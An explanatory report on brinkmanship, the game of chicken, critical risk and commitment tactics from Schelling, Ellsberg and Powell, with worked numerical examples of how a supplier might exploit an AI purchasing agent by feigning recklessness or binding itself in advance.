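# AI agents in brinkmanship: can a delegated negotiator be exploited by reckless or committed opponents?

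## Brinkmanship, the game of chicken and bargaining by delegate

Brinkmanship is bargaining by deliberately raising the risk of a disaster for both sides so that the other side gives way first. The US politician Adlai Stevenson probably coined the word in 1956 to attack the Cold War foreign policy of John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, who had praised the art of getting to the verge of war without getting into it. The tactic is also used in strikes, lawsuits and other disputes where a breakdown would hurt both sides badly. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) treated the threat of massive retaliation and taking the right of way from a taxi as parts of the same subject.

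Companies have begun to delegate ordinary bargaining to AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), agents already negotiate terms with suppliers and close deals, while firms are still working out how much authority to give them. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, describes a service that lets a company set a budget and some rules for an agent, which then chooses and buys software. A determined supplier could turn these routine deals into brinkmanship.

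Suppose an aircraft maker has an AI agent renegotiate the contract for one part. The supplier wants a steep price rise and knows that the aircraft maker's stock is low. It starts laying off the crew that makes the part instead of arguing over the price. Each day without a signed contract slightly raises the chance that the production line cannot restart in time. If it can't, the aircraft programme stalls and the supplier loses its biggest customer, which neither firm wants. The agent has to decide whether to sign. Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙), in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, quotes Vladimir Keil, head of the purchasing-agent company Lio, as warning that one part arriving two weeks late can cost a big project hundreds of millions of dollars.

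The aircraft maker is the principal, the party with the stake in the outcome, and the agent is the delegate that bargains on its behalf. A delegate can be a lawyer or an ambassador, but this report is mostly about language model agents, AI systems that are built on a large language model and choose actions or messages over several steps.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

The supplier could have made an ordinary threat to close the line for good unless the agent signed. But if the agent refused, carrying out the threat would ruin the supplier and by then gain it nothing, so an agent that understood the supplier's interests would have little reason to believe it.

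Layoffs avoid this problem because they start a process that may end in disaster without the supplier ever having to choose it. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" and explained it with two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to capsize the boat unless the other rows, the other will not believe him, since both would drown, but if he starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row. He does have to rock it, though. Schelling remarks that a government cannot frighten anyone by announcing that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today.

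Schelling defines brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", a risk that the side creating it does not completely control. He describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, rather than a cliff edge where one can stand firmly, look down and decide whether to jump. The two adversaries stand on the slope roped together, and neither is quite sure how much the next step will raise the risk of a fall.

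When an ordinary threat fails, the threatener must either carry out the disaster or lose credibility. If the threat is instead a one-in-twenty risk of disaster and the opponent doesn't give in, both sides still have a 95 per cent chance of escaping. The threatener can therefore bring itself to run the risk, and the opponent can believe that it will. The tactic is dangerous for the same reason, since people will accept a small chance of something they would never choose outright. Escaping once proves little, and Schelling compares it to surviving a single play of Russian roulette. Ten separate one-in-twenty risks carry a 40 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

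The uncertainty in a brinkmanship threat has to come from events that neither side fully controls. A vague threat is a poor substitute, because a threatener who says it will decide later whether to retaliate keeps the choice for itself, and the opponent can guess that the threatener will prefer not to when the time comes.

### The game of chicken

Game theory strips such contests down to a game named after a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve is the "chicken". Each player either stands firm or yields. Each would like the other to yield, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. Put the following payoffs on it, with the delegate's principal first in each cell and the opponent second:

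| | Opponent yields | Opponent stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegate yields** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| **Delegate stands firm** | 10, 0 | −90, −90 |

In the aircraft case, payoffs of 5 each mean that the firms split the disputed sum, payoffs of 10 and 0 mean that one firm takes all of it, and a payoff of −90 means that the line closes.

*A Primer on Game Theory* defines an equilibrium as an outcome in which each side has made its best response to the other. The delegate should yield if the opponent is going to stand firm, because 0 beats −90, and stand firm if the opponent is going to yield, because 10 beats 5. The same is true for the opponent, so there are two equilibria in which nobody randomises, each with one side standing firm and the other yielding. Splitting the sum is unstable, since each side could gain 5 by standing firm while the other yields. The payoffs do not determine which side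 will yield, and threats and commitments are attempts to settle this.

There is a third equilibrium, in which both players leave the choice partly to chance. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent stands firm. The delegate's two moves are then worth, on average:

- yield: 5(1 − *p*) + 0·*p* = 5 − 5*p*
- stand firm: 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* = 10 − 100*p*

The two are equal when 95*p* = 5, so *p* = 1/19, or about 5.3 per cent. Because the game is symmetrical, each player stands firm with this probability in the mixed equilibrium. Both stand firm, causing the disaster, with probability 1/361, or about 0.28 per cent. Each player's average payoff is 5 × 18/19, or about 4.74, slightly less than the 5 each would get if both always yielded.

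The equilibrium probability of 1/19 is also the threshold at which a sensible player changes its mind: yielding is the better move only if the chance that the opponent will stand firm is higher than that. So a reckless-looking opponent only has to raise the delegate's estimate above 1/19, which it can do without convincing the delegate that it is mad. The threshold falls as the disaster gets worse. If each side lost 10 instead of 90 when both stood firm, the threshold would be one-third. A careful delegate is therefore easiest to push around when the stakes are highest, at least in a single round. Contests over many rounds, with the risk rising as they go on, need a fuller theory.

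### Why the prisoner's dilemma is a different game

Experiments on cooperation often use chicken alongside the prisoner's dilemma, and readers can easily mistake a result from one for a result from the other. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) compares how players rank the outcomes in the two games. In both, a player's best outcome is to stand firm while the other yields, and the second best is for both to yield. The games differ in the worst outcome, which is yielding to someone who stands firm in the prisoner's dilemma and both players standing firm in chicken.

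Changing one cell of the matrix, from −90 to 1 for both players, turns chicken into a prisoner's dilemma, where standing firm is better whatever the other side does (10 against 5, or 1 against 0). Yielding to an opponent who is certain to stand firm now leaves the principal 1 worse off, whereas in chicken it leaves the principal 90 better off. An agent that always yields to aggressors is therefore making a mistake in the prisoner's dilemma and the right move in chicken, so a "cooperation" rate pooled across both games means very little. Visibly committing to stand firm can secure the full payoff of 10 in chicken, but it gains nothing in a one-round prisoner's dilemma because the opponent was going to stand firm anyway.

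The word "exploited" means different things in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, uses the prisoner's dilemma to argue that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm. A player exploited in that game would have done better to stand firm against the same opponent. In chicken, standing firm would not have helped a player who yielded to an opponent that could not turn aside.

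Some hard bargaining fits neither game. Oye passes on the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that anyone who sees a conflict should first consider whether the parties have any common interest at all. If the supplier would be better off closing its line than selling at the old price, it is neither bluffing nor engaging in brinkmanship when it holds firm.

### Making a threat believable

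A threat is credible when the other side believes the threatener will carry it out or may be unable to avoid doing so. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) lists four ways to make a threat credible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up something to forfeit if one backs down, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational.

The first two are forms of precommitment, which means visibly removing or penalising one's own option to yield before the other side chooses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window has precommitted, provided the other driver sees it. The last is recklessness, which can be real or feigned. A truly reckless opponent will not yield whatever the risk, while one feigning recklessness looks the same to the other side but would yield if it had to. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his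 1966 book on military threats, doubted that a responsible government could keep up such an act for long, and preferred arrangements that leave it no way to back out. A small firm with one large customer may worry less about its reputation.

Threats also differ in purpose. Deterrence is meant to keep the other side from starting something, while compellence, Schelling's term, is meant to make it do something or stop. Schelling illustrates the difference with a car parked across a road. The parked driver deters an oncoming driver by staying put, which leaves the oncoming driver to decide whether to collide. To compel the parked driver to move, the oncoming driver must be going too fast to stop, which is much harder to arrange.

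The supplier in the example is trying to compel the agent to sign. It has to start applying pressure before the agent complies, so the pressure must be something it can bear itself. A modest risk therefore suits it better than a certain catastrophe. The supplier also needs a deadline, or the agent can wait. And it must assure the agent that signing will end the pressure, since an agent that expects a second demand next month gains little by meeting the first. Promises can serve the same ends as threats. *Credible Commitments* gives the example of North Korea's nuclear programme, which outsiders could try to end by threatening to cut off aid or by offering investment. It holds that in practice promises compel better and threats deter better.

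### What a delegate changes, and what makes it exploitable

Delegating a decision changes the contest because the delegate may not do what the principal would have done. Schelling pointed out that an official with delegated authority in a crisis cannot necessarily reproduce the decision that a president and cabinet would have reached together. He describes proposals in the 1960s to let field commanders decide on nuclear weapons, partly so that the enemy would face military boldness instead of civilian hesitancy. Choosing a delegate can thus be a kind of threat, but it can also signal restraint. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic, before launching negotiating agents, has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. Such restraint is reasonable in an agent haggling over a second-hand bicycle, but an opponent who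 knows of it has also learned something about how hard the agent will push back.

A delegate is exploitable if its way of bargaining lets an opponent gain at the principal's expense by being reckless or committing in advance. Exploitability depends on the delegate's disposition, not on the quality of any one move. Suppose a delegate yields whenever it puts the chance that the opponent will stand firm above 1 in 19. The supplier binds itself, the delegate sees this and yields, and the principal gets 0. Yielding was the right move by then, since the only alternative was −90. But the supplier bound itself because it expected the delegate to yield. Had it expected the delegate to stand firm regardless, it would have done better to split the sum, because binding itself would have left both sides with −90. The delegate's disposition therefore leaves the principal 5 worse off than a split would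 have. Schelling gives a military example: an enemy who thinks you will run if he keeps advancing, and who sees a bridge behind you to run across, may keep advancing.

The word "adopting" matters in that definition because a delegate that yields to a truly reckless supplier has not been exploited. That supplier would have stood firm against anybody, so yielding saved the principal 90. A supplier that was only feigning recklessness would have backed down, so yielding to it gave away 10. The delegate usually cannot tell which of the two it is facing.

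Counting how often an agent yields is not enough to determine whether it is exploitable. That requires comparing both sides' payoffs when the opponent uses the tactic with their payoffs when it does not. A good delegate also needs more than resistance to exploitation. An agent that never yields gives opponents no reason to commit themselves, but when two such agents meet, both principals get −90. Some policies for responding to commitments fall between always yielding and never yielding, and some of these do much better than either extreme.

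For any of this to work, the opponent must be able to predict the delegate, which is sometimes easy. According to Bao, Keil told his interviewer that big companies lack the staff to haggle over purchases below $50,000, so a start-up can send them a bill for $40,000 and probably meet no resistance. The seller makes no threat but profits from a known habit of giving way. Keil argues that even an imperfect negotiating agent carries almost no risk on such purchases, because it beats not negotiating at all. He is probably right about small invoices, where the worst case is paying the asking price. His argument doesn't extend to contracts on which the other side can endanger a whole project, and Lio, by his account, keeps human engineers involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions. An AI delegate may also be easier to study than a human one, because an opponent with access to the same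 model could rehearse its threats hundreds of times before the talks.

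## Theory of risk contests: when seeming reckless pays

An opponent that rehearsed its threats against a copy of the delegate would mainly want to learn how much danger the delegate will tolerate before giving in. Ellsberg called that amount the critical risk in his lecture on blackmail, and the political scientist Robert Powell later built models of nuclear brinkmanship around the same idea.

### Critical risk

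Ellsberg started from a lopsided contest in which a threatener makes a demand and the victim complies or resists. If the victim resists, the threatener can accept that or carry out a punishment that harms both sides. The victim's critical risk is the highest probability of punishment at which resisting is still as good as complying.

In the aircraft case, winning is still worth 10 to the principal, signing 0 and a closed line −90. Let *r* be the probability that standing firm ends in disaster, and suppose that otherwise the supplier gives way. Standing firm is then worth

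10(1 − *r*) − 90*r* = 10 − 100*r*

which falls to 0, the value of signing, when *r* = 0.10. The delegate's critical risk is 10 per cent. In general it is the gap between winning and yielding (here 10) divided by the gap between winning and disaster (here 100). The one-round game of chicken gave a lower threshold, 5.3 per cent, because a delegate that yielded there still had a chance of an even split. Here the demand is already on the table and yielding means paying it in full.

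As in chicken, a worse disaster lowers the threshold, but a bigger demand raises it. The Daily Beast's *The GOP Masters of the Credible Threat* retells Ellsberg's story of a bank robber who gets cash from a frightened teller, notices there is more, and demands the rest. The teller refuses, although the threat is as believable as before. If the supplier doubled its demand, so that signing left the principal at −10, the delegate's critical risk would double to 20 per cent.

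Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, used the idea to explain why American pressure worked on the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962 and failed on North Vietnam in 1965. A coercer has to make the victim perceive a risk larger than the victim's critical risk. Moscow could remove its missiles without endangering its regime, and strong support at home made President Kennedy's ultimatum believable. Hanoi's critical risk looked much higher and the risk it perceived much lower, and Washington could do little about either. Ellsberg thought many American officials were wrong to believe that Hanoi had less at stake than they did. A supplier could make the same mistake about an aircraft maker.

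### Bidding in risk

The supplier has a critical risk too, and the outcome depends on both sides' critical risks. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, gave the concept firmer game-theoretic foundations by modelling a crisis in which the sides lack information about each other. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) contains the simplest version of this approach. The danger rises for as long as the crisis lasts, and each side decides only when to quit. Powell defines a side's resolve as the largest risk of disaster it would run to prevail, and writes it as (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*), where *w* is the payoff from winning, *s* the cost of submitting and *d* the cost of disaster. Setting *w* = 10, *s* = 0 and *d* = 90 gives 10 per cent again, so resolve is the same quantity as critical risk.

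Suppose the delegate's critical risk is 10 per cent, the supplier's is 15, and both sides know this. The delegate knows it would have to quit before the supplier did. Since it would lose anyway, it does better to lose before running any risk, so it signs at once. The same happens if both sides know only whose critical risk is higher. In this theory, a brinkmanship crisis happens only when the two sides are unsure who would hold out longer.

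With private information, each side knows its own critical risk but has to guess the other's. Powell compares the contest to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side willing to accept more risk wins, but both sides are exposed to risk up to the lower bid, because the contest stops when the lower bidder quits. Economists call this an all-pay, second-price auction. A side bids more if its own critical risk is higher, and less if it thinks its opponent is tough.

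Sides in this kind of contest run surprisingly little risk compared with their critical risk, which is the most they would accept in return for certain victory. Powell works out a case in which each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's critical risk is 10 per cent or less. A side whose own critical risk is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because holding on a little longer only somewhat improves its chance of winning. An opponent can therefore make such a delegate give in without pushing the risk anywhere near 10 per cent.

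In this model, the more resolute a side appears, the harder it can push and the better it does on average, at its opponent's expense, whether or not it really is resolute. Powell treats a "rogue" state as one willing to run larger risks than an ordinary state would, and finds that a reputation for being one raises its payoff. The danger is low when the supposed rogue looks weak, rises as it becomes harder to tell which side is tougher, and falls again once the rogue looks so much tougher that the other side stops resisting.

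Powell also considers what happens when one side reduces its own loss from disaster, in his case with missile defences. Halving the delegate's loss from 90 to 45 would raise its critical risk from 10 to about 18 per cent. The delegate would then push harder and get better terms on average. But if the opponent had looked clearly tougher, the change would also make it less clear which side was tougher, and Powell finds that disaster then becomes more likely unless the protection is close to perfect. A moderate stock of spare parts might have the same mixed effect for the aircraft maker.

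The side with more resolve usually wins these contests, but not always. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) models a crisis as a sequence of moves and finds that the more resolute state can lose, and that extra resolve can reduce its chance of winning. Schram and Kenkel's *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* analyses the brinkmanship framework more generally and finds that, broadly, more resolved actors take greater risks and do better.

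### A contest over several rounds

In Powell's equilibria, each side's bid is the best reply to the way the other actually bids. A real delegate may instead rely on fixed assumptions about how opponents behave, and feigning recklessness then becomes profitable.

Suppose that every round in which both sides stand firm carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. The payoffs are the same as before and now apply to both sides. At the start of each round the delegate compares signing now with standing firm for one more round and signing after that. Let *q* be its estimate of the chance that the opponent will quit during the round. One more round is then worth

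0.98 × 10*q* − 0.02 × 90 = 9.8*q* − 1.8

which is positive only if *q* is at least 18.4 per cent. The delegate stays if it thinks the opponent is at least that likely to quit, and otherwise signs.

The delegate starts with a 20 per cent belief that the opponent is truly reckless and will never quit. It assumes that any other opponent quits half the time in each round. Imagine 100 suppliers of whom 20 are reckless. About 40 of the other 80 quit in the first round, leaving 60 suppliers, a third of them reckless. After the second round 40 remain, half of them reckless, and after the third 30 remain, two-thirds of them reckless. (The disaster strikes every type equally often, so it doesn't affect these shares.)

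| Start of round | Belief that the opponent is truly reckless | Estimated chance that it quits this round | Delegate's move | Total risk run by the end of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | Stands firm | 2.0% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | Stands firm | 4.0% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | Stands firm | 5.9% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | Yields | 5.9% |

The delegate yields at the start of round four because 17 per cent is below its threshold of 18.4.

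Now suppose the opponent is sane and knows the delegate's rule. It holds out for three rounds, after which the delegate concedes. The chance that the disaster happens first is 5.9 per cent, well below the opponent's critical risk of 10 per cent. Its expected gain is 0.941 × 10 − 0.059 × 90, or about 4.1. Had it given up before the first round, it would have got 0 and the delegate's principal 10. The principal's expected payoff is now −5.3, worse than if the delegate had conceded at the start, because it bears the risk of disaster for all three rounds and the delegate still concedes in full.

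This delegate reasons sensibly from its assumptions about opponents. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, and its strategy would be worth about 3.2 to the principal if those assumptions were right. Looking more than one round ahead wouldn't change its decision, because its estimate of the chance that the opponent quits only goes down.

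The delegate wrongly assumes that a sane opponent quits half the time regardless of how the delegate bargains. An opponent that knows the delegate will sign in round four has no reason to quit in round three. The delegate treats persistence as evidence of recklessness, without allowing for a sane opponent that has studied it and is feigning recklessness. If more than about half of all opponents hold out for three rounds, for whatever reason, the delegate would do better to sign immediately.

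Adding feigners to the delegate's list of possible opponents would correct its beliefs but would not protect its principal. A delegate that expects the supplier to hold out exactly as long as necessary gains nothing by waiting three rounds. It has to either sign at once or convince the supplier that it will wait longer than a feigner can afford to.

### When the bluff fails

A feigner with a critical risk of 10 per cent can afford five rounds, which carry a total risk of 9.6 per cent, but not six, which carry 11.4. Whether its bluff pays therefore depends on how quickly the delegate comes to believe in it. Keep everything else in the example fixed and change only the delegate's starting belief:

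| Starting belief that the opponent is truly reckless | Rounds before the delegate yields | Total risk | Feigner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 5.9% | 4.1 |
| 10% | 4 | 7.8% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 6 | 11.4% | −1.4 |
| 1% | 8 | 14.9% | −4.9 |

Bluffing is no longer worthwhile when the delegate's starting belief that a supplier is reckless is below about 5.1 per cent. This leaves little margin for error, because a delegate that thinks one supplier in ten is reckless, rather than one in twenty, invites the tactic.

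The more sceptical delegate does worse against a supplier that really is reckless. Starting with a 5 per cent belief that the supplier is reckless, it stands firm for six rounds against an opponent that will never concede, with an expected loss of about 10, compared with about 5 for the delegate that starts at 20 per cent. Its scepticism also deters only those opponents that work out beforehand whether bluffing is worthwhile. A feigner that starts bluffing by mistake and survives the first round faces a combined risk of 9.6 per cent over the remaining five, so it is then worth carrying on.

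Before the talks begin, an opponent can raise the delegate's starting belief that it is reckless, for instance by publicly walking out on another customer or by letting slip that its owner no longer cares about the outcome. Raising that belief from 5 to 20 per cent turns the opponent's expected loss of 1.4 into an expected gain of 4.1. Above about 63 per cent, the delegate signs before the first round, so the opponent runs no risk.

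The opponent can also make each round more dangerous. This shouldn't help in equilibrium. Powell cites the economist Barry Nalebuff's result that when the risk in a crisis rises faster, both sides quit sooner and the total risk stays the same. But the delegate in the example is not playing an equilibrium strategy. If the risk were 5 per cent a round instead of 2, it would stay only if it thought the opponent was at least 47 per cent likely to quit. Its first estimate is 40 per cent, so it signs immediately.

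The opponent, however, may have misjudged the delegate. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) point out that a successful threat need not be carried out, so only the chance of error limits how large it should be. The threat may fail to persuade, or the disaster may happen by accident, so a sensible strategist keeps the threat as small as it can. A supplier that chose 5 per cent rounds and met an unexpectedly stubborn delegate would use up half its critical risk in the first round.

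### The uses of madness

Ellsberg gave another lecture in 1959 called "The Political Uses of Madness". McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, calls it the first and fullest statement of the idea that a blackmailer who threatens a ruinous war does better if he is "convincingly mad". President Nixon later coined the name "Madman Theory" for his hope that North Vietnam would think him capable of anything.

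According to McManus, Ellsberg described two kinds of useful madness. One is unpredictability, which leads the victim to think that the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". That is enough to make the victim yield if its critical risk is below 1 per cent, which happens when the disaster is terrible enough. The other is having abnormal payoffs. Such a blackmailer is consistent and calculating but doesn't mind war, or cares about nothing except total victory. In Powell's formula, a supplier that lost nothing from the closure of the line would have a resolve of 100 per cent, and no sensible delegate would try to outlast it.

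Schelling argued more generally that rationality can be a handicap in a conflict. A man who knocks at your door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate values that make them harder to discipline and better at coercing others. He also argued that rationality depends on such things as a working hearing aid, reliable mail and the rationality of one's agents, and is not a fixed part of anyone's character. A person can impair any of these things on purpose, so a supplier with sane owners could send an unreasonable negotiator.

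The same reasoning applies to the side receiving the threat. Schelling remarks that threats often fail to control madmen and small children, and he counts a cultivated inability to hear or understand as a real strategic advantage. A purchasing agent that never read the supplier's messages would be hard to intimidate, but it would also miss the news that the crew had gone.

A sane bargainer can profit from seeming reckless as long as some opponents really are. McManus describes a bargaining model by Acharya and Grillo in which one player may be crazy, making unreasonable offers and always picking the most aggressive option. They found that a rational leader can sometimes do better by pretending to be crazy. The feigning supplier in the example also relies on the existence of truly reckless suppliers, because a delegate certain it would never meet one would have no reason to take the threat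 seriously.

According to a historian's article in History News Network, *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, strategists around Harvard and the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, analysed and criticised the madman tactic in the late 1950s but did not advocate it. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant his theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave.

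### Promises a madman cannot make

Recklessness makes threats more believable, but it undermines the assurance that signing will end the pressure. A supplier reckless enough to close its line over this price may do so again next month. McManus cites her formal model with Kydd, in which a state can still attack after its demand has been met. A lower cost of war can then make peaceful coercion harder, because the target expects more conflict and doesn't want to give up anything that would weaken it.

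The effect is large in the earlier example, with a 20 per cent starting belief and 2 per cent rounds, if the delegate expects a second demand of the same size after it signs. Signing is now worth −10, and the delegate is willing to stay for another round even if it thinks the opponent is only 8.2 per cent likely to quit. It stands firm for five rounds instead of three. A feigner that wants only the first 10 has convinced the delegate that it will demand more, so its expected gain falls from 4.1 to 0.4.

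McManus argues that madness helps most in bargaining when it is narrow. A leader whom others see as fanatical about one issue and reasonable about everything else makes credible threats on that issue, and the other side can give in without expecting a string of further demands. Being prone to rage when provoked can also help, but less, because the opponent can still hope that defiance will go unpunished. Madness that extends to everything is a handicap. If a leader is insatiable, the opponent may decide to fight now instead of later, and if he lashes out at random, giving in does little to keep the opponent safe.

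This weakens the case for feigned recklessness but does not refute it. A supplier can feign recklessness over a single contract, and a buyer that will never deal with it again need not worry about a second demand. The tactic is less promising when the parties deal repeatedly. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) models indefinitely repeated bargaining between a proposer and someone who can veto the proposal. In the model, the more risk-seeking proposers resort to brinkmanship, which Hwang finds is likely to fail.

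### When both sides feign recklessness

The feigner in the example could count on the delegate to yield in round four. If the delegate is feigning too, that expectation is wrong from the start, and neither side finds out until after round four.

They may not stop then either. A side that expects the other to crack after one more round faces a further risk of only 2 per cent, far below its critical risk of 10 per cent, and the risk it has already survived no longer affects its choice. So it stays, and so does the other side if it reasons the same way. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) model the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time in *'We Haven't Got But One More Day'*, and argue that both sides lost control over the risk. In the supplier's contest, if each side keeps expecting the other to give way in the next round, the cumulative chance of disaster passes one-half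 in round 35.

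## Theory of commitment: who binds first and how to answer

If a supplier can visibly remove its own option to yield, it may not have to feign recklessness and run some risk while it waits for the delegate to give in. Suppose it agrees with its bank to forfeit its factory if it ever sells the part below the new price, and sends the delegate a copy of the agreement. With the same chicken payoffs as before, the delegate can accept the new price and get 0, or stand firm and get −90. If the delegate simply chooses its best response, it accepts, and the supplier gets 10 instead of the 5 it would get from a split.

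The delegate only has to believe that the agreement is real, not that the supplier is mad. Schelling compares the tactic to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that two parties heading for an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different times. A bargainer who commits gives up his own chance early and leaves the last chance to the other side.

### Getting out of a commitment

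In Schelling's main example, a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, so he can truthfully say he won't do it. The seller has to take $16,000 or keep the house.

But the seller can approach the third party, who gets nothing from the bet if the house sells for $16,000 and should therefore accept a modest sum to cancel it. Schelling concludes that such a contract mostly moves the negotiation to someone else, who may be harder to reach or less inclined to concede. The aircraft maker could likewise call the supplier's bank, which presumably doesn't want a factory that has just lost its biggest customer.

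The target of a commitment can also help the other side back down. Schelling suggests making the final terms hard to compare with the original demand, as when a union that has insisted on a particular wage accepts fringe benefits instead. The aircraft maker might offer a longer contract or payment in advance.

If the commitment is too tight for that, the target must have a defence in place before the other side commits. A police officer who writes a car's number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver makes any threat from the driver pointless. Schelling warns that being out of town when the messenger arrives with a threat does no good if the sender has already committed to it.

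### Delegates that cannot concede

A principal can commit itself by choosing a delegate that has no power to give way. Schelling imagines a house-buyer's agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Provided the seller knows this, the agent's lack of authority makes it a stronger bargainer. A delegate with its own incentives can have the same effect. For example, a car insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

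A company can quickly give an AI agent fixed instructions, such as a price ceiling. The ceiling strengthens the agent's position only if a supplier can check it and believes nobody at the company will lift it. A supplier that suspects a human manager is watching will ask to negotiate with that manager instead.

Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, argued that someone may do better by handing decisions to an agent with different preferences. In his example, a monopolist faces a possible newcomer. Once the newcomer has entered, sharing the market is more profitable than fighting, so a newcomer that expects the managers to care only about profit will enter. If it expects them to fight anyway, it will stay out, and the monopolist will earn more than it would have under profit-minded managers.

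The advantage can disappear when rivals copy it. The economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed this in 1987 for firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Suppose two firms have equal costs, and their product sells for $30 above cost, less $1 for every unit the two firms make in total. If both owners tell their managers to maximise profit, each firm earns $100. If only one owner also rewards sales, in the best proportion, that firm earns $112.50 and its rival earns $56.25. If both owners do so, each firm earns $72, and an owner who went back to rewarding profit alone would earn $64.

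Hiring aggressive managers costs these firms 28 per cent of their profits. In chicken, two delegates that cannot concede get −90 each.

### Reputations for obstinacy

Most bargainers have no perfect way to bind themselves, but they can behave as if they had. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, modelled two sides dividing a surplus when each has some chance of being obstinate. An obstinate side always demands the same share, accepts that much or more, and refuses anything less. A rational side can make the same demand and pretend. Once the two demands are incompatible, each side waits for the other to crack, and waiting is costly because both prefer money sooner. (A constant risk that the talks collapse and leave both sides with nothing has the same effect as impatience.)

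Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the shares that the two sides demand, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the rates at which they discount the future. In equilibrium, side 1 concedes at the rate

*r*₂(1 − *a*₁) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1)

The numerator is what side 2 loses by delaying its own concession, and the denominator is what it gains if side 1 concedes first. At this rate, side 2 is indifferent between waiting and conceding. The longer either side holds out, the more likely it seems to be obstinate. Abreu and Gul show that both reputations for obstinacy must reach certainty at the same moment, so the side that would otherwise get there later must concede at the start with some probability.

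For two equally patient sides, A and B, their formulas give these results. The last two columns show what a rational A or B can expect.

| A demands | B demands | Chance that A is obstinate | Chance that B is obstinate | Chance that B concedes at once | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% | 1% | 90% | 58% | 40% |
| 80% | 60% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 40% | 20% |

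When the two sides have equal reputations, each gets no more than it would have got by conceding immediately, and delay destroys about a fifth of the surplus. Raising the chance that A is obstinate from 1 to 10 per cent gains A 18 points, even though A will still usually be pretending. But if A also raises its demand to 80 per cent, it loses the whole advantage, because B would get so little by conceding that it has little to lose by waiting.

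If both sides are very unlikely to be obstinate and many different demands are possible, the delay disappears and the more patient side gets more of the surplus. A side twice as impatient as the other gets a third. An AI agent can wait indefinitely, but the aircraft maker's stock runs down, and the supplier will bargain according to how long the stock will last, not how long the agent can wait.

Earlier theory covered the case in which only one side might be obstinate. According to *Reputational Bargaining*, the game theorist Roger Myerson showed that when both sides are patient, the possibly obstinate side gets nearly everything it demands. A company that advertises its negotiating agent as always reasonable therefore risks conceding nearly everything demanded by an opponent who might be obstinate.

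Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the Abreu and Gul model in the laboratory. The data fitted the theory qualitatively, and people imitated the obstinate types that the experimenters had introduced. Some bargainers conceded in their opening demands.

### Three ways to answer a bound opponent

An opponent has reason to bind itself only if it expects the delegate to yield. How the delegate responds to bound opponents therefore affects how many of them it faces.

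Let *e* be the share of opponents that bind themselves whatever the delegate's policy is. Some of them are reckless, some have signed agreements for other reasons, and some are themselves delegates that never yield. The rest are strategic. They learn the delegate's policy first and bind themselves only if doing so benefits them. The delegate then sees whether its opponent has bound itself, and moves.

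If the delegate always yields, every strategic opponent binds itself and the principal gets 0. If the delegate never yields, the principal gets 10 from each strategic opponent, because those opponents give way, but −90 from each of the others.

The delegate can instead split with anyone willing to split, and refuse a bound opponent with a small probability *x*. Binding is then worth 10(1 − *x*) − 90*x*, or 10 − 100*x*, to a strategic opponent that could have had 5 from a split. It pays only if *x* is below 5 per cent. A delegate that refuses just over 5 per cent of the time has removed the incentive, even though it still yields to bound opponents almost 95 per cent of the time. The principal's average payoffs are:

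- always yielding: 0
- never yielding: 10(1 − *e*) − 90*e* = 10 − 100*e*
- refusing just over 5 per cent of the time: about 5(1 − *e*) − 0.05 × 90*e* = 5 − 9.5*e*

Never yielding and occasional refusal are equally good when 10 − 100*e* = 5 − 9.5*e*, which gives *e* = 5/90.5, or about 5.5 per cent. The value of occasional refusal falls to 0, the same as always yielding, when *e* = 5/9.5, or about 53 per cent.

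| Share bound whatever happens (*e*) | Always yields | Never yields | Refuses just over 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 2% | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 25% | 0 | −15 | 2.6 |
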